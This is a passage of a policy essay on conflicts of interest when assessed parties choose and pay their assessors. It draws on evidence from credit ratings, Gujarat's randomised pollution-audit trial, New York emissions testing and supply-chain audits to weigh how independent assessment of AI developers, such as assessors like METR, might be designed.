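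Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010, which found that structured securities defaulted unusually often compared with other bonds of the same rating. Structured securities were also Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008. This fits the view that money made Moody's lenient, but it fits equally well with the view that Moody's misjudged the risk by mistake, because these securities were also the newest and hardest to model.

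Commercial pressure probably inflated structured ratings. Analysts often set ratings above those their models produced, and went further above them when a competitor was more generous. Issuers also got better ratings from the agency they used most. Model error cannot explain these patterns. The findings don't show how much of the loss commercial pressure caused, and the error about simultaneous defaults may well have caused more. The two causes could also have reinforced each other, since an agency whose clients liked the results had little reason to look for faults in its model.

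### Private ratings held by US insurers

Since the crisis, a new market has developed for "private letter" ratings, which usually only the issuer and selected investors can see. US life insurers use them to show regulators how risky their bonds are, which helps determine how much capital the insurers must hold. According to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), these ratings accounted for 42% of the securities filings that the NAIC, the national association of insurance regulators, reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier. S&P Global (2026) reports that bonds with such ratings made up 9.7% of the bonds life insurers acquired in the third quarter of 2025, at a cost of nearly $30 billion.

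Smaller, specialised agencies rate most private securities. They rated about 7,000 in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three large agencies stayed at around 1,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor.

An NAIC office grades some bonds itself, which provides a second opinion that issuers do not pay for a favourable result. The NAIC looked at 109 securities that its staff had graded before they moved to a private rating in 2023. The private rating was higher for about 97% of them, by an average of 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024).

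Shopping for ratings could produce the result of that comparison by itself. An insurer has little reason to replace an official grade with a private one unless the private one is better, so nearly all the switches would be upgrades even if private agencies disagreed with the NAIC only at random. A fair test would need private ratings for a random sample of the bonds the NAIC had graded. The NAIC withdrew the comparison after the industry objected, according to a June 2026 report in The Royal Gazette.

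Fitch used the withdrawn figures in a December 2024 report arguing that private ratings from smaller agencies were inflated, and republished the report in May 2025. KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, replied that Fitch was relying on retracted data to win business in private credit. Fitch answered, in The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, that studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions and that it would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new information. The two firms compete for the same customers, which is a reason to give little weight to what either says about the other.

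The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has no such interest. In October 2025 it warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings, which could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness" (*BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025)). The warning was about incentives and did not include a measurement of rating inflation.

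In June 2026, Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reported that privately rated bonds were twice as likely as publicly rated bonds with the same rating to become impaired (to lose value that the insurer did not expect to recover), but that agencies downgraded them less often. Unlike the NAIC's comparison, this one uses what later happened to the bonds. Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) describes the private ratings as "systematically more inflated and less accurate". The researchers also found that insurers hit harder by a 2021 change in capital rules went on to buy more privately rated bonds, which suggests that some wanted the ratings because they reduced the capital insurers had to hold.

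They estimate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if regulators treated privately rated bonds like comparable public ones. This estimate is less certain than the main finding because it assumes a two-notch downgrade for every private rating. The strongest effects were among bonds below investment grade, but S&P Global found that about 95% of insurers' recent purchases of privately rated bonds were investment grade. KBRA disputed the study's methods and its reading of the evidence in a reply titled *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*.

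The NAIC can now challenge a private rating, but only if its own grade differs by at least three notches, according to an NAIC brief. The average gap in the withdrawn comparison was 2.74 notches, just under that threshold.

### Payment or selection?

An issuer normally both chooses and pays its rating agency, so most of these studies can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of paying, though some come closer than others.

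| Evidence | What differed in the comparison | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether investors or issuers paid S&P | Mainly payment |
| Becker and Milbourn | How strong a rival Fitch was, with issuers paying throughout | Mainly selection |
| Griffin, Nickerson and Tang | How generous the competing agency was on the same deal | Mainly selection |
| Efing and Hau | How much business the issuer gave the agency | Cannot separate them |
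| Griffin and Tang | The agency's ratings and its own model | Cannot separate them |
| Columbia researchers | Private and public ratings | Cannot separate them |

Even the first three overlap. When S&P began charging issuers, it also gave them the option of not paying, and Jiang and colleagues think the ratings rose because issuers gained bargaining power. In the studies of competition, agencies lost fees when they lost clients. If issuers had chosen the agencies without paying them, the agencies might have had no reason to please them.

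Competition from an agency paid by investors seems to have had the opposite effect to competition from Fitch. Griffin and colleagues cite a study by Han Xia, which found that the quality of S&P's ratings improved when Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, entered the market. Competition may therefore be harmful only when issuers can take their business to the rival.

None of the agencies in these studies was like Transluce, which OpenAI chose but does not pay. The rating evidence makes it likely that an assessor will be lenient if a developer both pays it and can replace it, especially when outsiders can't check the verdict. Whether an unpaid assessor would also be lenient depends on whether the hope of being invited back influences it as a fee would. We can't tell from the ratings market, because the agencies that issuers chose were nearly always paid.

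## Which reforms of the credit rating market worked?

Most reforms that followed the financial crisis tried to make rating agencies more careful but left issuers free to choose them. The boldest proposal, to have a board assign the agencies, never came into force.

| Reform | What happened to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give agencies that weren't hired the same data (US, 2010) | In force, almost unused | It failed to produce second opinions |
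| Greater legal liability (US, 2010) | Partly in force, but waived where inflation had been worst | Corporate ratings became lower, not more accurate |
| Rotation of agencies (EU, 2013) | In force for a product that had nearly vanished | Almost none |
| Two ratings for each structured security (EU, 2013) | In force, but the issuer picks both agencies | No clean test |
| Entry by an investor-paid agency (US) | One small agency entered | S&P's ratings improved |
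| Assignment by a board (US, proposed 2010) | Never adopted | None from ratings |

### Data for agencies that nobody hired

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, amended its Rule 17g-5 to give every registered agency the unpublished data it needs to rate a structured security. Since June 2010, the arranger has had to share what it gives the agency it hires with the others, through a password-protected website. Kane (2020), in *The SEC’s Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*, explained that the SEC wanted unhired agencies to publish ratings of their own, which might expose ratings that the issuer's money had influenced. (An NRSRO is a rating agency registered with the SEC.)

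Hardly any unhired agencies used the data to produce ratings. Dayen (2013), in *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform*, wrote that they had produced none two years into the programme. Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* (2020) reported that the SEC still hadn't been able to find one after ten years. Intralinks sells the websites that arrangers use to comply with the rule, so it had little reason to understate the rule's effect.

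The likely explanation is cost. To rate a security backed by commercial property loans, an agency may have to visit up to 65% of the properties, and nobody pays for an unsolicited rating. Proving more accurate than its rivals may not win the agency later business either, because issuers decide whom to hire and have no reason to reward an agency for being stricter.

Some agencies published criticism instead, which is much cheaper. Dayen quotes a 2013 Bloomberg report that Fitch wasn't rating a deal linked to a Manhattan skyscraper after it said investors needed more protection. Moody's and Kroll (now KBRA) gave the securities top grades. Investors could consider Fitch's warning, but the issuer had the ratings it wanted.

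In 2019 the SEC told its staff to evaluate the programme after receiving a comment that it wasn't achieving its goals. The rule was still in force in 2024, when the SEC argued that unsolicited ratings might be difficult or impossible to produce without it. That may well be true, but agencies had not produced them after a decade of access. Access without payment therefore failed, but nobody has tried paying the second agency from a common fund.

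To limit an agency's dependence on any one client, Rule 17g-5 also bars it from rating a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. In the earlier invented example, cutting the largest client's share of income from 60% to 10% would lower the chance of exposure needed to keep an assessor honest from 0.3 to 0.05. The SEC (2025) notes that it once gave KBRA a temporary exemption. Young agencies tend to have few clients, so a strict cap can protect independence but also keep them out of the market.

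### Did liability make ratings more accurate?

An accountant who agrees to be quoted as an expert in an American offering document can be liable to investors if the quoted opinion is misleading. An SEC rule used to exempt registered rating agencies from this liability. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, abolished the exemption in July 2010.

The large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. But SEC rules required the offering document for a public asset-backed security to disclose the rating if the sale depended on it. Issuers therefore couldn't lawfully include the rating or leave it out, and new public deals stalled. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not object if it omitted the ratings. They first allowed this for six months, then extended it indefinitely in November 2010.

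The agencies had won, so no one learned how they would rate structured securities under expert liability. GlobalCapital's *Republicans Move To Reinstate Credit-Rater Liability Exemption* reported that House Republicans also moved to restore the old exemption. Dodd-Frank called for a further rule to make agencies liable in much the same way as accountants and securities analysts. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, written six years after the act, found that the SEC had not proposed one. It predicted that the agencies would challenge any such rule by arguing that the First Amendment protects their ratings as opinions.

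Other parts of the act did take effect, including one that made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had recklessly failed to investigate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate bond ratings became lower after the act, but found no evidence that they became more accurate. Agencies gave more "false warnings", meaning ratings below investment grade for bonds that did not default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades gave investors less information than before.

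The price reactions are better evidence than the false warnings, which usually rise when an agency lowers its ratings because most bonds below investment grade don't default in any given year, even if their ratings are correct. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations by erring on the strict side. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, so Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

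The study can't isolate the effect of liability, because Dodd-Frank also introduced annual inspections and new disclosure rules. It also covers corporate bonds, where rating inflation had been modest. Greater strictness might have done more good in structured finance, where the SEC staff had waived expert liability. Still, the result suggests a risk in penalizing only leniency, because an agency can avoid the penalties by being too strict with everyone, without learning anything more about the borrowers.

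### Rotation and double ratings in Europe

European Union rules that came into force in June 2013 restricted the issuer's choice of agency. One rule required issuers to rotate agencies for re-securitisations, which are securities backed by debt that has already been securitised. After rating one originator's re-securitisations for four years, an agency had to stop rating new ones from that originator for as long as its previous contract had lasted, up to four years. The European Commission had proposed rotation for a much wider range of ratings.

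The final rule applied to very little, because investors had mostly lost interest in re-securitisations after the crisis and the EU banned most new ones from 2019. When the Commission reviewed the rules in 2016, it did not propose extending rotation to other products. Rotation for credit ratings is therefore almost as untested as assignment.

Wider rotation might not have reduced leniency. An agency that must soon give up a client has less future business with that client to protect. But rotation also guarantees that a contract will become available, and because the issuer chooses the successor, agencies might compete harder to be chosen.

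The EU also required issuers to hire at least two agencies for every structured security. Issuers had to consider at least one agency with no more than 10% of the market and keep a record if they didn't appoint one. The two-agency rule covered far more business than rotation did, but it let the issuer pick both agencies. Two ratings had given buyers of CDOs little protection before the crisis.

The rule could still help by giving smaller agencies work, or by making it harder to hide a disagreement. Its effect on accuracy is hard to measure because it applied to the whole European market at once, and the rules for American deals, the natural comparison, were changing too.

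### When the newcomer answers to investors

The most encouraging result concerns Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors that, unlike Fitch, could not take issuers' business away from S&P. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings followed the company's credit risk more closely, and its rating changes carried more information.

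Xia attributes the improvement to S&P's concern for its reputation. Once Egan-Jones covered a company, investors had a second opinion from an agency the company didn't pay, so a generous S&P rating was easier to spot.

However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it started with companies that investors had begun to worry about, S&P may have been looking at them more carefully for the same reason. Fazeli's finding about high-yield bonds suggests that Egan-Jones also has biases. But a biased rater can still be a useful check on another agency if their biases differ.

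Investor-paid rating has not spread far on its own. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee gives the standard reason that ratings are a public good, which investors can use without paying. He proposes that investors choose the agency that rates a structured security and that the issuer pay for the rating. That would solve the funding problem, though some investors might still choose an agency that gives generous ratings.

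Egan-Jones has changed since the period Xia studied. According to the SEC's 2025 staff report, it and KBRA now issue most of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Egan-Jones also wants to resume rating government debt and asset-backed securities, which it lost permission to rate more than a decade ago. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the firm had the financial and managerial resources to rate them with integrity, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). After the SEC's decision in August, Egan-Jones published its "path to registration" and said its existing registrations were unaffected, which implies the SEC had turned it down.

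### The board that Congress did not create

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers of structured securities from choosing their rating agency and created a board to assign the work instead. *No Franken-scare for Moody's* (Barr, 2010) reported that investors doubted the amendment would do the agencies further financial damage.

The SEC's request for comment in the Federal Register (2011) describes the design. An issuer wanting a first rating would apply to the board, which would pick an agency from those it had judged qualified for that type of security. The board could use a lottery, a rota or another method, and could send more work to agencies with better records. It could not ask which agency the issuer preferred. The agency could refuse the job if it explained why in writing. The issuer would still pay, and could hire other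 agencies for additional ratings once it had the assigned one. According to Demos' *Rating Agencies and Franken Amendment*, which argued for the plan, investors' representatives would hold a majority on the board, and issuers and agencies would have at least one seat each.

The final Dodd-Frank Act left the amendment out. Instead, section 939F told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". Any system the SEC set up had to use the Senate's design unless the SEC found a better one. Brookings reads the section as an order to create the board if the SEC endorsed no other business model. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reads it as permission to act if the SEC thinks a new system is needed. GAO's reading fits the wording better, and it means the SEC was free not to create a system.

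The SEC also had little outside pressure to act. GAO found that slightly more comment letters opposed every alternative payment model than supported assignment. The letters are weak evidence about the merits, since anyone with a stake can write one, but they showed the SEC that it would face opposition if it acted.

SEC staff delivered their report in December 2012, several months late. They doubted that assigning agencies would do much to reduce ratings shopping if issuers could buy extra ratings, and they worried that some agencies would not take part. They recommended only a roundtable, which the SEC held on 14 May 2013. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) lists separate panels on assignment, unsolicited ratings and other ways of paying agencies. Dayen reports that market participants warned of new conflicts of interest, high costs and uncertainty, and that the meeting produced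 no real agenda for next steps.

The SEC has not adopted an assignment system, though Section 939F is still in the U.S. Code. In February 2020 Kane said that an SEC advisory subcommittee was considering alternative payment models. The history shows that assignment is hard to enact when the law leaves the regulator a choice and the industry opposes it. Because no system was adopted, this case provides no evidence on whether assigned agencies would rate more accurately.

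### Would assignment have worked?

Critics of assignment worry that an agency guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well. It might accept more jobs than it could handle, or spend too little on each. To address this, the Senate proposed evaluating every agency at least once a year and giving more work to the accurate ones.

But accuracy takes a long time to measure. Suppose that a careful agency's AAA securities each have a 0.1% chance of defaulting within five years, and a lax agency's each have a 0.5% chance. If defaults are independent and each agency rates 200 such securities, the lax agency has a 37% chance of seeing no defaults in those five years. A board that looked only at AAA defaults would often be unable to distinguish the two agencies. It could also compare lower grades and later downgrades, but agencies would adapt to whatever it measured. The SEC's notice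 suggests that agencies might rate too low if judged over a long period and too high if judged over a short one.

Issuers don't reward accuracy either, and they often reward leniency. Even a plain lottery would remove the reward for leniency, but it would not make a lazy agency work harder. The board would also have to inspect the agencies' work or drop poor performers from its list.

Capture is a harder problem. An agency might try to please the board instead of the issuer, and the SEC asked whether politicians could pressure the agency or the board. Giving investors a majority on the board would not make it neutral, since Brookings notes that many investors wanted inflated ratings before the crisis. A lottery leaves the board less power to abuse but gives it no way to reward good work. One compromise is a lottery whose odds depend on a published formula. People would then argue about the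 formula in public, and nobody could control which agency was assigned to an individual case.

Free-riding is a weaker objection to assignment than to investor payment, because the issuer still pays under assignment. But investors might check less themselves if they took the board's choice as a "stamp of approval", in the words of the SEC's notice. That would work against other parts of Dodd-Frank, which told regulators to stop relying on ratings. Brookings, however, would let regulators use ratings for structured securities again if an independent body assigned the agencies at random, because it doubts that regulators can attract the expertise to judge these securities themselves.

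Fees would also need attention, since an agency with guaranteed work could overcharge. The SEC asked whether the board should set fees, and whether it might pay half at the start and the rest over the life of the security, withholding any unpaid balance after a default. Withholding payment would give the agency a financial reason to rate accurately, but it could also make agencies too strict, as liability seems to have done.

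The most serious flaw in the Senate's plan was that it covered only the first rating. An assigned agency could still give a generous rating in the hope that the issuer would later hire it for another. Congress could have barred agencies from selling other ratings to issuers whose securities they had been assigned, but this would have been awkward because there were so few agencies. As of 2011, the three largest had issued about 94% of outstanding structured finance ratings.

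That is less of an obstacle now, at least for mortgage securities, because a board would have more competent agencies to choose from than in 2011. The SEC's staff report shows that in the first half of 2024, Fitch rated 63% of newly issued American mortgage-backed securities by value, DBRS 46% and KBRA 42.5%, while S&P and Moody's each rated less than 15%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many deals have several ratings. Until there is such a board, issuers can choose from the same wider range of agencies.

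## Does it help when someone else assigns and pays the auditor?

The US Senate's plan to assign credit rating agencies never took effect, but the Indian state of Gujarat has tested a similar idea on pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, ran with four economists. A second team re-measured the pollution soon after many of the auditors' visits, which provided a direct check on whether the auditors' reports were right.

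### How plants hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because the board's inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. Every year, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private firm to audit them. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the board.

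The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

These safeguards did not produce honest reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, and some audits reportedly sold for less than half that. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

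### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The 240 control plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things.

The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. Any certified firm could volunteer, and more did than the trial could use. The researchers paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.

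The third change was the back-check. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the original visit. The auditors knew their readings might be checked. If the checks were independent of one another, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have had an 89% chance of facing at least one back-check. In the first year, a bad result carried no fixed penalty, though auditors may have worried about losing their place in the scheme.

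In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero, and one who understated pollution scored below zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. Because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, auditors lost more from consistent bias than from carelessness.

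The changes were meant to support each other. A plant can't drop an auditor it didn't choose, so assignment reduces the chance of losing a client over an honest failing verdict (q in the earlier catering example) to zero. The plant can still offer a bribe, but back-checks make exposure more likely, so an auditor would demand a larger one. The higher fee lets an auditor do the work without losing money.

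### Honest reports and cleaner plants

Late in the second year, the researchers ran back-checks in both groups without telling the auditors that control plants were included. The percentages below follow from their regression estimates.

| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
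| According to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

For every 100 violations that the back-checks found, auditors hired by the plants reported 35, and assigned auditors reported 86. The four changes together therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance.

Auditors at control plants also often reported results just inside the limit. For particulates, an air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, against 19% of the back-checks. Such a result keeps the plant legal without looking suspiciously clean. Assigned auditors did this less, but 39% of their readings still fell in that range, against 14% of the back-checks.

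Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen, so some may have run their equipment more carefully for the audit. That could account for part of the 29-point gap even if the auditor was honest. But it does not easily explain why so many readings were just inside the limit, and it does not explain the difference between the two groups, since plants in both knew their audit dates.

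In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings across the two groups and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants the researchers had assigned. The same firm reported differently depending on who hired it, who paid it and whether anyone would check its work, so the trial had not only replaced dishonest firms with honest ones. An assessor's good character is therefore a weak answer to concerns about letting the audited party choose its assessor.

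Plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board seldom cut off a plant's power unless it was far over the limit.

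The estimate of 0.21 also depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because these plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were just as bad. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

Assigning auditors did not reduce the share of plants that filed no audit in a given year, which was roughly 30% in both groups. Some of these plants had closed or said the rules didn't apply to them, and others risked a penalty.

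### Which of the four changes did the work?

The researchers introduced assignment, the pooled fee and the back-checks together, in the same plants. The trial is therefore strong evidence for the package, but it can't show what assignment would achieve alone. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have tested each change separately and got a useful answer. Duflo and colleagues doubt that assignment alone would be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

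The effect of accuracy pay is easier to isolate because it began a year later. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. This comparison is not randomised, since every treatment plant got the new pay scheme at once, but the control group shows no similar jump.

The first year's results suggest why accuracy pay may have been needed. Reported pollution was initially 0.22 standard deviations higher at treatment plants than at control plants, but on the fitted trend, that gap had almost vanished by the end of the year. Duflo and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that plants were cleaning up, but that can't explain why reported pollution rose suddenly when the bonus was introduced. Some assigned auditors may have relaxed after finding that nothing happened to those who failed a back-check. If so, the effects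 of assignment and back-checks may fade unless a bad result has consequences for the auditor.

Back-checks may also help by themselves. Late in the trial, audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at control plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. Presumably the firms realised that someone might check those plants too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

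A blogger, gulzar05 (2015), objects that the old system was so bad that improving on it proves little, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The first objection is a good reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere, since a field whose auditors at least do the measurements has less to gain. Still, Gujarat's old system had the same basic structure as bond rating, and more formal safeguards than many such systems.

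### What Gujarat and India did next

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015 that cited the trial. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the board acted on the study's recommendations to allocate auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

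The reform extended the trial's ideas to the whole state, which left no control group, so it is hard to know whether the gains lasted. Duflo and colleagues had measured results for only two years, and they warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

India's national rules are less clear about who assigns the auditor. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. Under rule 13, assignment to specific projects "shall be done by a random assignment method". But the auditors' tasks in rule 3 include audits undertaken "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. Rule 12 also refers to tasks that either the company or the government may assign.

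These can be reconciled in two ways. Random assignment may cover only the audits the government orders, with companies still free to choose the auditor for others. Rule 4 fits this reading, because it lets auditors enter a site and take samples only when a government body has assigned the audit. Alternatively, a company may request an audit and a random draw then decides who does it. The difference matters because, under the first reading, a company could still pick the auditor for some of its own reports.

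India's rules adopt random assignment in principle but omit much of what made it credible in the Gujarat trial. They leave fees to later guidelines and don't specify whether the money will come from a common pool. They don't require random back-checks, though government inspections continue, and an official's report can override an auditor's if they conflict. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the project or audit their own earlier work. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

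### Fixed fees when the customer still chooses

New York State sets the fee for vehicle emissions tests but lets drivers choose any licensed garage to do the inspection. The garage collects about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, whether the car passes or fails.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. About 93% of cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.09 with controls for neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Because only 7% of cars fail, each extra rival meant a pass for roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

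Even with the flat fee, garages had a reason to be lenient, as in the earlier example with K clients. They wanted future repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year per car, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

Bennett and colleagues found several patterns that fit leniency better than the possibility that places with many garages had cleaner cars or better mechanics, though nobody re-measured the cars' emissions. Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at garages that test only their own organisation's fleet and so have no customers to lose. The effect also appeared in cars built before the 2001 model year, which a mechanic could pass more easily by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer, but was almost absent in newer cars, which faced a stricter rule about recently erased codes.

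New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Most garages that closed during the study had been testing cars for less than two years, so new garages urgently needed customers and had little reputation to protect. This is some reason to be cautious about relying on new entrants to improve a market where clients choose their auditor.

In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. That was about one audit for every thousand of the year's roughly seven million tests, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers repeated one reading in five. The comparison is loose because one audit can cover many of a garage's practices, but it suggests that occasional checks may not be enough to outweigh what garages gain from leniency.

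### When the factory pays for its own audit

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to look for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar problems at the factories that supply them. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) compared 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

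The auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the result.

This evidence comes closer to testing payment alone than any from the ratings market. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the same company did every audit. Factories seeking a certificate may have picked the auditor in a small share of cases, but excluding those audits did not change the results. Payment therefore seems to matter even when the client has little control over selection, though its effect is far smaller than that of the package of reforms in Gujarat.

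However, nobody repeated these audits, so a higher count of violations might reflect fussier auditors rather than more accurate ones. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member also added 0.14 violations to the average report, so four or five courses made about as much difference as changing who paid. Teams with longer-serving auditors found more violations too, though the gain shrank with each year of service. If an assignment scheme drew on less capable auditors, their lower skill could offset some of the benefit of independence.

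Independence from both sides isn't always best, either. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The brand's auditors worked for the party that would be embarrassed if a factory hid its problems. Letting the user of a report choose the auditor may therefore help, as long as that user wants the truth, which some buyers of inflated credit ratings did not.

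### Does changing the auditor regularly help?

Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before, which supports rotating auditors. The study controlled for the number of previous audits, so the result doesn't just reflect factories improving with each visit. Returning auditors may have become too friendly with the managers, or may have only looked in the same places as last time, but the data can't distinguish these explanations.

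Evidence from financial auditing, where rotation is compulsory in many places, is less encouraging. An American public company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely, but the partner in charge must change every five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the effects from 2008 to 2014 in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. According to CPA Practice Advisor, their data came from the regulator and covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 compulsory partner changes. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought the benefits of a fresh look. Audit teams worked more hours after a change and fees fell, but both trends later reversed.

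Kuang and Li, in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, also found no material improvement. They found limited evidence of the opposite effect. Accounts audited soon after a change of partner were somewhat more likely to need correcting later, especially when the audit firm was fairly new to the client. New auditors may miss things because they don't yet know the client's business.

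These American studies are a weak test of independence, because a new partner at the same audit firm has the same reason to keep the client happy. Italy makes companies change the whole audit firm, but Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the audit firm's term. New auditors charged 16% less than normal in the first year while working 17% more hours, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees.

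The early dip in quality suggests auditors need time to learn a client's business. An AI assessor that takes weeks to understand a developer's internal systems would probably face the same problem. The discount suggests firms competed hard for each vacancy. But nobody re-audited the companies, so Cameran and colleagues judged quality from patterns in the reported earnings, a method that can miss a false statement that looks ordinary.

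Under Gujarat's old rules, plants chose their own auditors but had to change them after three years, and false reports were still common. Rotation might work better if a neutral body chose each successor, but no study here tests that. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor must invest heavily in learning about a client, a neutral body could assign it for several years at a time. That would preserve expertise without letting the client decide whether to renew the contract.

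The ratings below concern how well the evidence isolates each fix.

| Fix | Most relevant evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Most false reports disappeared in Gujarat, but other changes came with it. New York garages became more lenient where customers had more choice. | Strong as part of the package, moderate alone |
| Pooled pay | Also part of Gujarat's package. Factory auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory paid, but fixed fees did not prevent leniency in New York. | Strong as part of the package, moderate alone |
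| Back-checks | Also part of Gujarat's package. Firms that had recently faced one seemed to report more honestly even at plants that had hired them. | Strong as part of the package, suggestive alone |
| Accuracy pay | Reported pollution jumped when it began in Gujarat, but the timing was not randomised. | Moderate |
| Rotation | Returning factory auditors reported 4% fewer violations. American studies of financial audits found little or no benefit, and the Italian study found lower quality after a change. | Weak, with some evidence of harm |

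## Are assessors chosen by AI developers becoming lenient?

Nobody can tell yet whether assessors chosen by AI developers are becoming lenient. METR, the assessor with the most published work, has made several findings unfavorable to the developers it assessed. But the record is short, much of it comes from METR, and developers have removed parts of it.

### How AI assessment differs from ratings and arbitration

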